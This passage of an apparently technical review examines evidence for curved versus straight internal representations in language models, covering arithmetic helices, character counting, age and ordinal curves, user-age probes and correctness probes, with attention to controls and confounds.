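Extra waves in a curve can also make a probe respond to values far from the one it was fitted to detect. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model tracks the number of characters so far in a line of text, and fits a probe for each of 150 counts. Each probe responds most strongly to its own count, less to nearby counts, and then more again to counts further away. The paper attributes this pattern to squeezing a rippled curve into few dimensions. A probe for one level of a graded quantity could therefore give weak false alarms at distant levels.

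### Four claims that need separate evidence

A curve in the activations may belong to a different quantity from the one under study, and it may not affect the output. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) divide the usual claim into four: the quantity can be decoded from the activations, its values form a particular shape, the shape belongs to that quantity rather than a related one, and the output depends on the shape. They tested all four in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Pythia, using models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models added or multiplied pairs of numbers below 100, and the tests used the activation at the equals sign. The 108 quantities tested include the digits, carries and partial products of written arithmetic. A case is one quantity in one model at one of five layers, with the activations unaltered or preprocessed in one of two ways.

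The decodability test checked whether the centroids differed more than they did after the labels were randomly shuffled. The shape test compared six named candidates, including a line, a circle and a helix, with a cubic polynomial. The winning shape had to make the data at least about 150 times as probable as the polynomial did.

To test whether a shape belonged to the quantity it was fitted to, they listed related quantities in advance, removed the directions that encode them and fitted the shapes again. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 is fixed by 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the last digit may belong to that partial product instead. They counted a shape as the quantity's own only if its lead over the polynomial grew after the removal. To test whether the model uses the shape, they replaced the activation's coordinates along the shape's directions (five at most) with their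 averages. The shape passed if this changed the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 logits (the units of the model's raw scores) more than random directions did.

| Claim | Cases that passed |
|---|---|
| Decodable (unaltered activations only) | 1,445 of 1,620 (89%) |
| One exact shape strongly supported | 338 of 1,457 (23%) |
| Shape owned by the quantity | 253 of 1,330 (19%) |
| Output depends on the shape's directions | about 42% of 1,330 |
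| All four | 46 of 1,330 (3%) |

The rows have different totals because some cases had too little data for a shape fit, and fewer than half of the quantities had a list of related ones. All 338 strongly supported shapes were either ribbons, meaning helices whose radius changes with the value, or tori, which combine two circles of different periods. Some of the claims can hold for a quantity while others fail. For example, the last digit of the answer was decodable in all three models and formed a ribbon or a torus, and on average the output depended on the shape's directions in two of the models. But the shape was not specific to the last digit in any of the 30 cases with a verdict.

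Owned and inherited shapes were about equally likely to affect the output (41 and 42 percent), so evidence that a shape is owned isn't evidence that the model uses it. Removing the shape's directions lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, compared with 12.6 points for removing everything the probe used. A shape can therefore account for much, but not all, of a probe's causal effect.

The 3 percent figure probably underestimates how often shapes are real and used, because a shape that survives the removal with a somewhat smaller lead counts as inherited. Kumar and colleagues also call the figure conservative. But their test of causal use can overcount curves. It deletes the directions that a curve occupies, which would damage the output even if later layers read only a straight line within them. Bhalla and colleagues came closer to testing the curve itself. They moved activations smoothly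 from one centroid to the next, and the colours and temperatures that the model named changed smoothly too. But unless a straight path between the same centroids did worse, this wouldn't show that the bend matters.

For safety-relevant quantities, the hardest claim to establish is likely to be ownership, meaning that the curve represents the quantity itself rather than something correlated with it. We can work out from arithmetic which quantities are related to a carry, but nobody has an equally complete list for harmfulness, which varies with topic, alarming vocabulary and the model's tendency to refuse.

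### Imposing a shape during training

Training a model with and without a given shape is a more direct way to find out whether the shape can help with computation. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, did this for numbers. They trained small language models from scratch on web text in which 2 percent of the tokens were addition problems with numbers up to 999. In some runs they added a penalty that pulled the activations for the numbers towards a helix:

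[cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100, 1000; x/1000]

The penalty compares the similarities between all pairs of numbers with those on the target helix, so it constrains the curve's shape but not its position, orientation or size. It was active only between 5 and 40 percent of the way through training.

In a model with 53 million parameters, adding a helix-based penalty during training raised average accuracy on held-out addition problems from 18 to 70 percent. These averages cover the whole of training and eight runs, with each version using its own best learning rate. The gain was similar at 190 and 505 million parameters. A helix with the numbers assigned to the wrong points gave no gain, so the extra penalty alone does not explain the result.

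The helix suits addition because adding 7 turns each circle by a fixed angle and raises the last coordinate by a fixed amount, whatever the starting number. Multiplication has no such rule. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on several operations at once, the helix raised addition and subtraction scores by 12 to 21 points at the earlier checkpoints and lowered multiplication scores by 11 to 12.

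The headline figure overstates how much the exact helix matters. The models' tokenizer turns every number up to 999 into a single token, so the models have to learn that 47 is four tens and seven units. In a variant of the experiment, splitting numbers into digits sped up learning about as much as the best penalty did, and adding the penalty as well gave little further speedup. Using a separate circle for each digit worked almost as well as the helix. The benefit seems to come from making place value easy to read, which several shapes can do.

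These experiments show that a suitable shape can speed up learning, but a normally trained model may not have found the same solution. Hong and colleagues have some evidence on this from OLMo-2. Swapping in the helix coordinates of a wrong number destroyed accuracy wherever the model could add, so the model does use those dimensions to represent the numbers it adds. Moving activations onto a perfect helix never helped. A good curve was also present long before the model could use it to answer questions such as "three months after March". In the 7-billion-parameter model, the geometry of numbers and months reached half its final strength by 21 billion training tokens, while the ability to answer such questions took 84 or 630 billion, depending on the concept.

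The evidence is also narrow. The models trained from scratch had at most 1.07 billion parameters and 1.2 billion training tokens. Hong and colleagues tried fine-tuning with shapes for 36 kinds of concept. Shapes that did not already contain the answers reliably improved results only for numbers and months. Nobody has shown in this way that a curve helps a model represent confidence, harmfulness or honesty.

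### Controls to demand

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that centroids alone are not enough to show that a curve is real, because individual tokens may scatter widely around them. Any claim that a model uses the curve should also include a comparison with random directions. Five directions drawn at random from 4,096 dimensions contain on average only 0.12 percent of the variance, so deleting them changes very little. Kumar and colleagues drew their random directions this way. In one test, Hong and colleagues made the comparison stricter by using control directions that removed as much variance as the directions under study.

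Shuffling the labels of individual prompts tests only whether the centroids differ at all, and so whether the quantity can be decoded. Testing the shape requires keeping the centroids fixed and shuffling which value each one stands for. This test is weak when the scale has few levels. Four levels of severity have only 12 distinct orders, if reversed orders count as the same, so even a perfect fit to the true order has a 1 in 12 probability of arising by chance. With five levels, the probability is 1 in 60.

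David and Fomin (2026) give an example of the relabelling test in *Context Is King*. They wrote prompts that declared a new, scrambled order for the days of the week, then measured the rank correlation between the distances among the seven days' centroids and the distances on a ring. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation averaged 0.87 for a ring in the declared order and −0.03 for the calendar ring. The declared order fitted best of all 5,040 possible orderings. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the calendar ring instead, so a shape measured in one model may be absent in another.

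To check whether the shape depends on phrasing, researchers can reword the prompt templates. David and Fomin averaged over questions, commands and short stories, whereas Kumar and colleagues used a single prompt format. In another experiment, David and Fomin described a family tree whose members were arbitrary tokens and asked about it in 36 ways. The wording of the question accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the positions of the tokens' activations, but their positions relative to one another stayed largely the same. A probe with a fixed threshold could therefore fail when the wording changes, even if the shape stays the same.

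Held-out values, which the previous section used to compare a line with a spline, can also expose a horseshoe if the error is measured in all dimensions. The path of perpendicular steps looks smooth in a plot of two components, and a spline predicts its missing points well there. But in the full space, a missing point lies at least 0.71 of a step from any prediction based on the other centroids. On a smooth curve with closely spaced values, the error is a small fraction of a step.

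Finally, a topology test checks whether a curve closes into a loop. The usual method, persistent homology, connects points that lie within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records the range over which any loop remains open. David and Fomin found a dominant loop when the prompt arranged weekdays in a cycle, and none when it arranged them in a tree. The test doesn't depend on the labels or on the shape's orientation. It can't distinguish a straight line from an arch because neither contains a loop. For most graded safety quantities, it can therefore rule out a ring but can't show that the scale is curved.

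## Age and other ordered quantities

Age is a good worked example because the difference between two ages is exact, whereas someone has to judge how much more harmful one request is than another. Wurgaft and colleagues concluded that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages along a curve, and that steering along the curve produces more natural output than steering across it. Their evidence comes from numbers that the model is about to output, so it supports much weaker conclusions about what a model assumes about a person's age.

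### The age curve in Llama 3.1 8B

Each prompt gave Alice's age, stated that Bob was some number of years older, and ended with the words "Bob is", so the next token should be Bob's age. Alice's age ran from 1 to 99 and the difference from 1 to 10. Wurgaft and colleagues kept the 909 combinations that made Bob 10 to 100 years old, about ten for each of the 91 ages. They then ran a spline through the layer 28 centroids, as they did for letters and months.

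They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each age, they averaged the model's output probabilities into a list with one entry for each possible answer and one for all tokens that are not ages. They measured the distance between two such lists, p and q, as √(½Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²), which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. Distance along the output curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the activation curve, but only 0.36 with straight-line distance between activations, the lowest straight-line correlation of the four quantities they tested this way.

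The correlation of 0.999 mainly shows that the steps between consecutive ages are fairly even on both curves. On a curve with two ends, the distance between two ages is the sum of the steps between them, so it grows with the number of steps whatever the curve's shape. If the steps on the two curves varied independently, each by 10 percent around its average, the two sets of distances over 91 ages would still have a correlation of about 0.999.

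The correlation of 0.36 between straight-line distance and distance along the output curve is more informative. It would be almost 1 if the ages were evenly spaced on a straight line, 0.99 on a half-circle, and 0.63 on a circle with 10 and 100 side by side. The ages must depart much further from a line, but the correlation doesn't show which curve they follow. Straight-line distance may stop growing after a gap of a few years. For example, if the distance for a gap of g years were proportional to 1 − e^(−g/1.5), it would reach 96 percent of its maximum at five years, and the correlation would be 0.36. A coil that came back near itself every ten years, as the last digit repeats, would also lower the correlation, and noise from averaging only ten prompts could contribute.

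### Steering along the curve and across it

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the curve affects the output by moving the activation from one age's centroid to another's in 50 steps. They inserted each point into 16 prompts and averaged the resulting output probabilities. Probability shifted smoothly through the ages in between when the path followed the curve, but jumped between ages that are not neighbours when the path was straight.

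They scored how unnatural the outputs were by comparing them with the output curve, which they had fitted to the model's undisturbed answers. For an output p and the nearest point q on that curve, the score is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. For ages, the scores over the 50 steps added up to 5.21 along the curve and 13.49 along the straight line. Dividing by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap of 0.90 for the curve and 0.76 for the line.

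The two interventions also differ in how much of the activation they replace. Steering along the curve replaces only the 64 principal components that contain the curve and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation. The straight-line version replaces the whole activation with a blend of two centroids, which erases everything specific to the prompt. Some of the difference in scores could therefore come from lost context. The comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction, because the curve version keeps any trace of the prompt's original age outside the 64 components. A fair comparison would run both paths within the same 64 components. Ordinary steering differs from both interventions because it adds a vector to the prompt's own activation instead of replacing any of it.

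The scores at each step would help separate the two explanations. Lost context should make outputs less natural along the whole straight path, including its ends, while leaving the curve should do so mostly in the middle. Wurgaft and colleagues report that near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more probable than any single value of the quantity. This suggests that leaving the curve does make outputs less natural, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between 5.21 and 13.49 this explains.

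They also ran the test in reverse, choosing 20 evenly spaced points on the output curve between two ages and searching for activations that would produce those outputs. If the outputs depend on the activation curve, the activations they found should lie near it. They measured this with an R², which is 1 if the path through these activations lies exactly on the activation curve and falls as the path moves away from it. For ages, R² was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line between the same centroids.

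| Quantity | Unnaturalness along curve | Unnaturalness along line | R² of path found by search | R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Ages gave the weakest match of the four, with more than half of the variation in the path lying off the curve. The search started from the straight line and could adjust only 32 of the 64 components, which made the curve harder to find. But for ages, months and letters, it also included a small penalty that kept the length of the activation close to a blend of the lengths at the two ends. This penalty favours paths that bow outwards, because the middle of a straight path is usually closer to zero than its ends are. The weekday search found the curve without this penalty, so the penalty can't explain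 the whole pattern.

Straight-line steering still works when the concept lies on a straight line, according to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same work.

### An age or a number?

At the last token of these prompts, four layers from the end of the model, the activation has to encode which number comes next. The curve may therefore represent numbers between 10 and 100 in general rather than age specifically, which is the ownership problem from the previous section. A comparable task about weights or prices would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study doesn't include one.

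A belief about a person's age would also affect the model's output less directly, since it might change the vocabulary, examples or advice over hundreds of tokens without the model ever stating a number. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks in which the output is the concept itself and looked only at the next token. They list refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion as concepts on which their account remains untested.

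Two of their other experiments suggest that such shapes also occur outside familiar sequences. In one, they assigned unrelated nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long sequence of these words generated by a random walk, so that each word was a neighbour of the previous one on the grid. The activations formed a curved sheet that reproduced the grid. Distance along the sheet correlated with distance between outputs at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distance. Karkada and colleagues trace the shapes of months and historical years to patterns in ordinary text, but this grid existed only in the prompt.

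In the other, they asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday. When they grouped the prompts by the number of days added, each group formed its own ring, and the rings stacked into a curved cylinder. The model was less certain of its answer when it had to add more days. A single centroid per weekday would have averaged away the differences between the rings. The age centroids average over differences of 1 to 10 years, so they could hide something similar.

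### Counting characters in a line

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studies character counts, which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses but doesn't output. The model needs these counts to predict where lines will break in text with a fixed line width, but its input tokens don't include them. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each character count.

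The average activations for the 150 counts follow a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² from a linear probe does not show that the count lies along a straight line.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses these six dimensions. Deleting them made its predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, where the last line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Making this replacement within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

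The study also explains why the bend is useful. An attention head compares two activations by transforming each linearly and taking their dot product. If the character count i and the line width k each lay along a single direction, this product would be proportional to i × k, which rises with both and does not peak where they match. If they lie on curves instead, a head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the product peaks when the line is nearly full. The researchers found heads that do this with different offsets. One of these heads alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but the heads' combined output estimates the remaining space precisely.

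The bend also makes it easier to tell neighbouring counts apart. If 150 counts lay along one direction, either the gaps between neighbours would be small or the largest counts would need very long vectors. A curve can separate neighbours while keeping all the vectors about equally long.

Later in the same model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word, each between 1 and 15, lie on simpler, only moderately curved paths in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The model then only has to determine which of the two is larger, and a flat boundary is enough for that. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. A model can therefore represent a quantity along a strongly curved path where it has to match the quantity against another value, but along a nearly straight one where it only has to compare sizes.

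This is stronger evidence for a useful curve than the age experiment provides, because it identifies an operation that a single direction could not support. However, it covers only one unusually well-defined task in one model.

### Brackets, tables and size words

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looks for similar curves on four tasks in three smaller models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. The tasks cover how deeply a token is nested in brackets, how far a line of Python code is indented, a cell's row and column in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. The table below lists how many principal components capture 90 percent of the variance among the centroids, and how the best probe score on held-out data ranges across models. Scores are R² for order of magnitude and accuracy for the other tasks.

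| Quantity | Components for 90% of variance | Best probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, 0–10 | 1 | 0.53–0.57 |
| Table column, 0–8 | 1 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Table row, 0–14 | 1–4 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Indentation, 0–5 | 2–3 (1 in some Qwen layers) | 0.94–0.95 |
| Order of magnitude, 0–8 | 4–5 | 0.54–0.69 |

The paper describes bracket depth and table column as one-dimensional curves, but a single component explains more than 90 percent of the variance in each case, so the curves can bend only slightly. For the half-circle in the earlier toy example, the first component explained only 81 percent. It is doubtful that bracket depth forms even a graded line, because the centroid for depth 0 points in its own direction while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. The component may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them.

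A linear probe could partly predict order of magnitude, but the centroids showed no clear order. In the Gemma models, none of the 20 sparse autoencoder features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily with it. A probe can therefore work moderately well on a quantity whose representation has no clear geometric shape.

Replacing the first three components with those of a token that had a different value sharply reduced the probes' accuracy, by 0.65 to 0.83 for table columns, while replacing random directions had almost no effect. The probes therefore depend on those components, but the researchers did not test whether the model's output also depends on them. The measured shape can vary between models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the row and column numbers of a table followed rippling curves like those for character counts.

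*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) gives a reason to expect a straight line when a model only needs to compare values. Suppose that later layers use only a score sᵢ = w·hᵢ for each of N ordered items, where hᵢ is the model's vector for item i and w has length 1, and that each item must score at least γ more than the one before. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the arrangement with the smallest total Σ‖hᵢ‖². Any part of hᵢ perpendicular to w adds to this total without changing the score, so the best arrangement puts every item on the line through w. The scores in this arrangement average zero, which makes the total equal to the sum of (sⱼ − sᵢ)² over all pairs, divided by N. Each difference is at least γ(j − i), and all of them reach this minimum only when neighbouring scores differ by exactly γ, so the items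 are also evenly spaced.

The proof assumes a fixed linear readout and pure comparison, but the attention heads that detect the end of a line have to find a match. In Singh's experiment, a one-layer transformer trained only on comparisons between neighbours in a list of 15 items generalised to more distant pairs. At its best point in training, the items' positions along the first principal component correlated at 0.96 with their ranks.

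Singh then examined Qwen2.5 1.5B and concluded that size words from "tiny" to "gigantic" lie roughly along a line, as do the digits, but the months do not. The size words were the most tightly ordered. The digits had a correlation of 0.81 with the second component, and "0" was an outlier on the first. The months' correlation was only 0.41, which 12 unrelated items would match or exceed about one time in five.

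This is only weak support for a line, because points evenly spaced on a half-circle would also have a correlation of 0.99 with their first component. Singh also presented each word alone, used one small model and made no interventions. The best probe directions for sizes, digits and months were nearly perpendicular to each other, which is some evidence against a general direction for "more".

### A model's guess at its user's age

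For safety, the most important age is usually the user's. A child and an adult may need different answers to the same question, and a model can base its answer on a guess about the user's age without stating that guess.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for guesses about the user's age in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 Chat. They had language models write 4,000 conversations in which the user was a child (under 13), an adolescent (13 to 17), an adult (18 to 64) or an older adult. After each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is" and trained one linear probe per group on the activation at the last token. The probes identified the right group 98 percent of the time. A second set of probes used the activation at the end of the user's message, before any mention of age, and reached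 96 percent.

They then steered the model along the probes' directions while it answered 30 questions whose answers might depend on age. They had GPT-4 label which of two answers to each question suited an older adult and which suited an adolescent. Its labels were right for all 30 questions with the second set of probes and for 27 with the first, compared with about 15 expected from guessing. The second set steered better despite being slightly less accurate, another case in which the best direction for reading was not the best for steering.

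The reading accuracy is poor evidence that the model has a belief about its user. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without a language model, and it also reached 98 percent for age. The classifier did equally well on the user's turns alone, so the cues were in what the simulated users wrote. Some of the cues reflected the writing style of the model that produced the text, since a classifier trained on conversations from GPT-3.5 scored only 88 percent on those from LLaMA-2 Chat.

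Some published probes pass this check. Spelling alone predicted the release dates of songs, films and books with an R² of 0.16, while published probes on LLaMA-2 reached 0.79 to 0.89. For age, as Garg points out, the model may still have a belief about its user, but probe accuracy on these conversations can't establish that it does. The steering result is separate evidence, since a classifier that uses only words can't change what the model writes. But the steering may have brought in topics and phrases associated with an age group without changing any belief about the user.

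Probes trained on obvious cues may also fail in ordinary use. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained its age probes on 1,282 short user introductions, with one class per age group and another for no information. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained similar probes for 13 attributes, including gender, education and income but not age, on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. It then tested them on conversations without added cues, most of them real chats or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The correct label was whatever the model answered when asked about the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, macro-F1, which counts every class equally, fell from 0.99 on explicit cues to 0.43 on these conversations. Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored 0.70.

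Holmov and colleagues also steered much more effectively without using a curve. They trained a linear map from the activation to 128 numbers and another linear map back, so that those numbers carried the model's answers about the user. In Llama, a straight steering vector in this smaller space changed 78 percent of the model's answers about the target attribute, compared with 21 percent for an ordinary difference-of-means vector. The vector in the smaller space also changed 37 percent of the answers about other attributes. When an ordinary steering vector works poorly, the cause may be a badly chosen direction rather than a curved representation.

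None of these studies measured the shape of the representation of inferred user age, and there seems to be no published measurement. Chen and colleagues' probes use a separate direction for each of the four age groups, and their accuracy doesn't reveal how the groups are arranged. Even if the groups lay on a straight line, where no linear score can be high for adolescents and low for both children and adults, picking the highest of the four scores could still identify every group. The steering test compared only two groups, and any two points lie on a straight line, so it couldn't reveal a curve. The groups also cover very different age ranges, 5 years for adolescents and 47 for adults, so even plotting them would reveal little about spacing.

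A proper measurement would need many exact ages and conversations that suggest an age without stating it. The researcher could label each conversation with the probabilities that the model gives to each age when asked, as Holmov and colleagues do, and take the activations from the end of the user's message. The next step would be to compare how well a line and a curve fit ages left out of the fitting, and to check both against a classifier that uses only the words. Until someone does this, a dashboard or filter that reads a user's age from activations has no measured basis for treating a score halfway between "adolescent" and "adult" as an age of about 18.

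## Confidence and correctness

"Confidence" can mean at least four different things in a language model, and each could have its own shape. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney".

- Output probability is the probability that the model gave to the tokens of "Sydney". In a variant known as P(True), researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of the reply "True".
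- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%".
- An internal correctness signal is a pattern in the activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. It could mark "Sydney" as wrong even if the output probability and the stated confidence were both high.
- A belief distribution spreads probability over many values. Asked for Canberra's population, a model might favour numbers between 400,000 and 500,000, and the width of that range would express its uncertainty.

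These measures can disagree widely on the same questions. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used three of them to predict which questions a model would get wrong, in eight settings. AUCs were 0.72 to 0.84 for P(True), 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the activations, and 0.50 to 0.59 for stated confidence. Stated confidence took only 3 to 19 distinct values, although the prompt asked for the full range from 0 to 100 and discouraged round numbers, while P(True) took hundreds. The shape measured for one kind of confidence is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the others.

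### Right and wrong answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the internal correctness signal in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They mainly used TruthfulQA, which supplies right and wrong answers to 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They gave the models a question followed by one of these answers and recorded the activation at the last token. A linear probe separated right from wrong answers with AUCs from 0.80 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 in Llama 3.2 3B.

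Despite its title, the paper reports a flat subspace and a shift between two averages. The experiments used partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the label, and changed how many of these directions a probe could use. In every model, AUC was highest with 2 to 8 directions and fell with more. GPT-2's AUC, for example, fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. But a single direction was only 0.02 to 0.07 below the best AUC in every model.

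The probe combines the extra directions into a single direction, so they don't imply that correctness is represented in several dimensions. With a right-or-wrong label, the first direction is the difference between the class means. Each further direction lets the probe tilt towards the Fisher discriminant, which also takes the scatter within each class into account. The best number of directions therefore partly reflects how far the data lets the probe tilt before it starts to fit noise.

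Within the subspace, Cho and colleagues could replace the probe with a simpler rule that assigns each new answer to the nearer of two centroids, the average representation of right answers and that of wrong answers. This rule matched the trained probe to within 0.02 AUC. Classifiers that allow curved boundaries did no better, and using two or three centroids per class did slightly worse, so right and wrong answers each seem to form a single cluster.

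None of these tests could reveal a curve across degrees of correctness, because the labels have only two values. Suppose a model stored the chance of being right along the half-circle from the earlier toy example, and the answers past its midpoint were right. A flat boundary through the middle would separate the two classes perfectly, so a classifier with a curved boundary would do no better. The tests are evidence only against curves that fold back across the flat boundary.

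The correctness direction also modestly affects what models write. When Cho and colleagues added it to Qwen2 7B's activations during generation, the error rate on 617 held-out questions fell from 61 percent at the most negative strength to 52 percent at the most positive. The unsteered model's error rate was 56 percent, and random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Across six models, the effect of the correctness direction ranged from 2.8 to 10 points.

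Erasing the direction reduced detection to chance in all five models tested, but this can't show how many dimensions the signal has, because erasing one well-chosen direction is in theory enough to prevent detection of a two-valued label. Cho and colleagues therefore also used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of activation space and swaps the first k rotated coordinates between a right and a wrong example. If those coordinates carry the signal, the swap should flip the prediction. In five models, the swaps worked best with k between 1 and 5.

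The direction a probe finds depends heavily on the dataset it is trained on. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored below chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, even though a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. Training on several datasets raised the average AUC on unseen ones to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models tested, but hardly raised it in the GPT-2 models.

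*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with science, biology and TruthfulQA questions. Across five models, no two of the three directions, one per question set, had a cosine above about 0.31, and most pairs were much closer to perpendicular. The probes may be detecting several kinds of correctness or cues specific to each dataset. Either way, no single "correctness line" has been established whose straightness we could test.

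Another limitation is that these probes read answers that researchers supplied. Armstrong and colleagues also had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used their science direction to choose among them. Accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0 to 35.3 percent, whereas choosing a correct answer whenever the model had written one would have given 46.7 percent.

### Degrees of correctness

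Researchers need graded labels to find the shape of correctness as a graded quantity. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) produced such labels by asking a model each question 50 times and recording how often it was right. They then fitted a linear probe to the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the activation's position along a single direction correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.80.

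This is the most direct evidence that correctness varies along a line, but with a correlation of 0.80, the relationship could easily be curved as well as noisy. Grouping questions by accuracy and testing whether a line or a curve better fits held-out groups would help show which it is.

A related quantity is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which can differ from whether the claim is true. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) assembled 20,611 medical claims, each with one of four evidence grades from very low to high. Linear probes on 22 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters distinguished each grade from the rest with a median AUC of 0.72. A score computed from the probes' outputs had a median rank correlation of 0.37 with the true grade.

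When asked for the grade directly, the models were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the probes and 25 percent for random guessing. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because always answering "low" would have scored 49 percent, more than the typical probe. Rank correlation is more informative. On the same claims, the median was 0.34 for the probes, which recovered some of the correct order, and −0.03 for the stated grades, which recovered none.

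Much of what the probes recovered came from the wording of the claims. Nearly all the claims with very low support came from one database of trial reports, while most of the highly graded ones came from other sources with their own style. The probes didn't transfer across medical topics or grading systems. Larger models gave no better results: on the Qwen3 models, the AUC was 0.76 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.70 at 14 billion. Tayebi Arasteh's data could be used to test whether the centroids of the four grades lie on a line or an arc, but the analysis used linear readouts, which can recover the order of the grades in either case.

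### Do activations contain more than the output?

Researchers build correctness probes mainly because they hope that activations contain information the output doesn't express. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) supported this view in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*. Their probes detected errors better than existing methods did, but generalised only within a type of skill. Miao and Ungar go further, arguing that models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated because the models don't use a signal that is already present.

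Armstrong and colleagues reported results that support the same view. They scored each candidate answer by its position along the correctness direction and compared this with scoring by the average log-probability of its tokens. Using the direction was up to 32 percentage points more accurate on science questions. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy was 72 to 81 percent, compared with 29 to 40 percent for log-probability.

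These gains may depend partly on the choice of baseline. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens depends on how common the wording is as well as whether the model favours the answer, so it can understate how much information the output contains. Cho and colleagues compared activations with P(True) instead. On three ordinary datasets, the two performed about equally well in Qwen2 7B, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97 for centroid distance and 0.93 to 0.95 for P(True).

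Other recent studies mostly find that activations add little once the comparison is fair. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a detector that already used the output raised the AUC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 in one model and 0.06 in the other, and by less than 0.005 on another task. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved accuracy over features of the prompt by about three points or less, which was within the noise. It argues that a model's activations must encode whether to refuse, because the model makes that decision, but the model need not represent whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world as well as the answer.

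Question difficulty explains much of what is left. *Knowing Without Naming* predicted a model's errors from how often five other models failed on the same question, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, which was higher than that of the probe on the model's own activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues likewise found that, on standard evaluations, probes on a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than probes on another model's activations. If probes mostly detect difficulty, the direction that Miao and Ungar found may run from hard questions to easy ones, and the model need not be assessing its own ability at all.

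There is some evidence that activations carry a signal about correctness beyond the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness before the model had stated an answer. Adding activations to log-probabilities raised the AUC by 0.15, but by only about 0.05 once the baseline included features of the question. Difficulty can't explain differences between right and wrong attempts at the same question, yet a probe on the activations still reached 0.74 on 73 such pairs.

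*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) built a task in which the candidate answers contain no clues. An ant moves around a grid, and the model judges a proposed final position. On short paths, the probe had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's preference between accepting and rejecting the position. On paths too long for the model to follow, both were near chance. Activations can therefore contain a partial result that the output doesn't use. But for ordinary generated answers, the same paper found that ten features of the visible text did at least as well as probes.

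TruthfulQA remains the case with a large gap between probes and output-based measures. In the four models where Cho and colleagues compared them, probes had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while P(True) and other output-based measures had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64. Cho and colleagues suggest that models confidently assert misconceptions, so the output reflects the mistaken belief. But the right answers on TruthfulQA may tend to be more cautious, and the probes may be detecting that caution. Their checks on answer length and unseen paraphrases wouldn't rule this out, because a paraphrase of a cautious answer is usually cautious too. A classifier that uses only the words, like the one Garg applied to user age, would be a better check.

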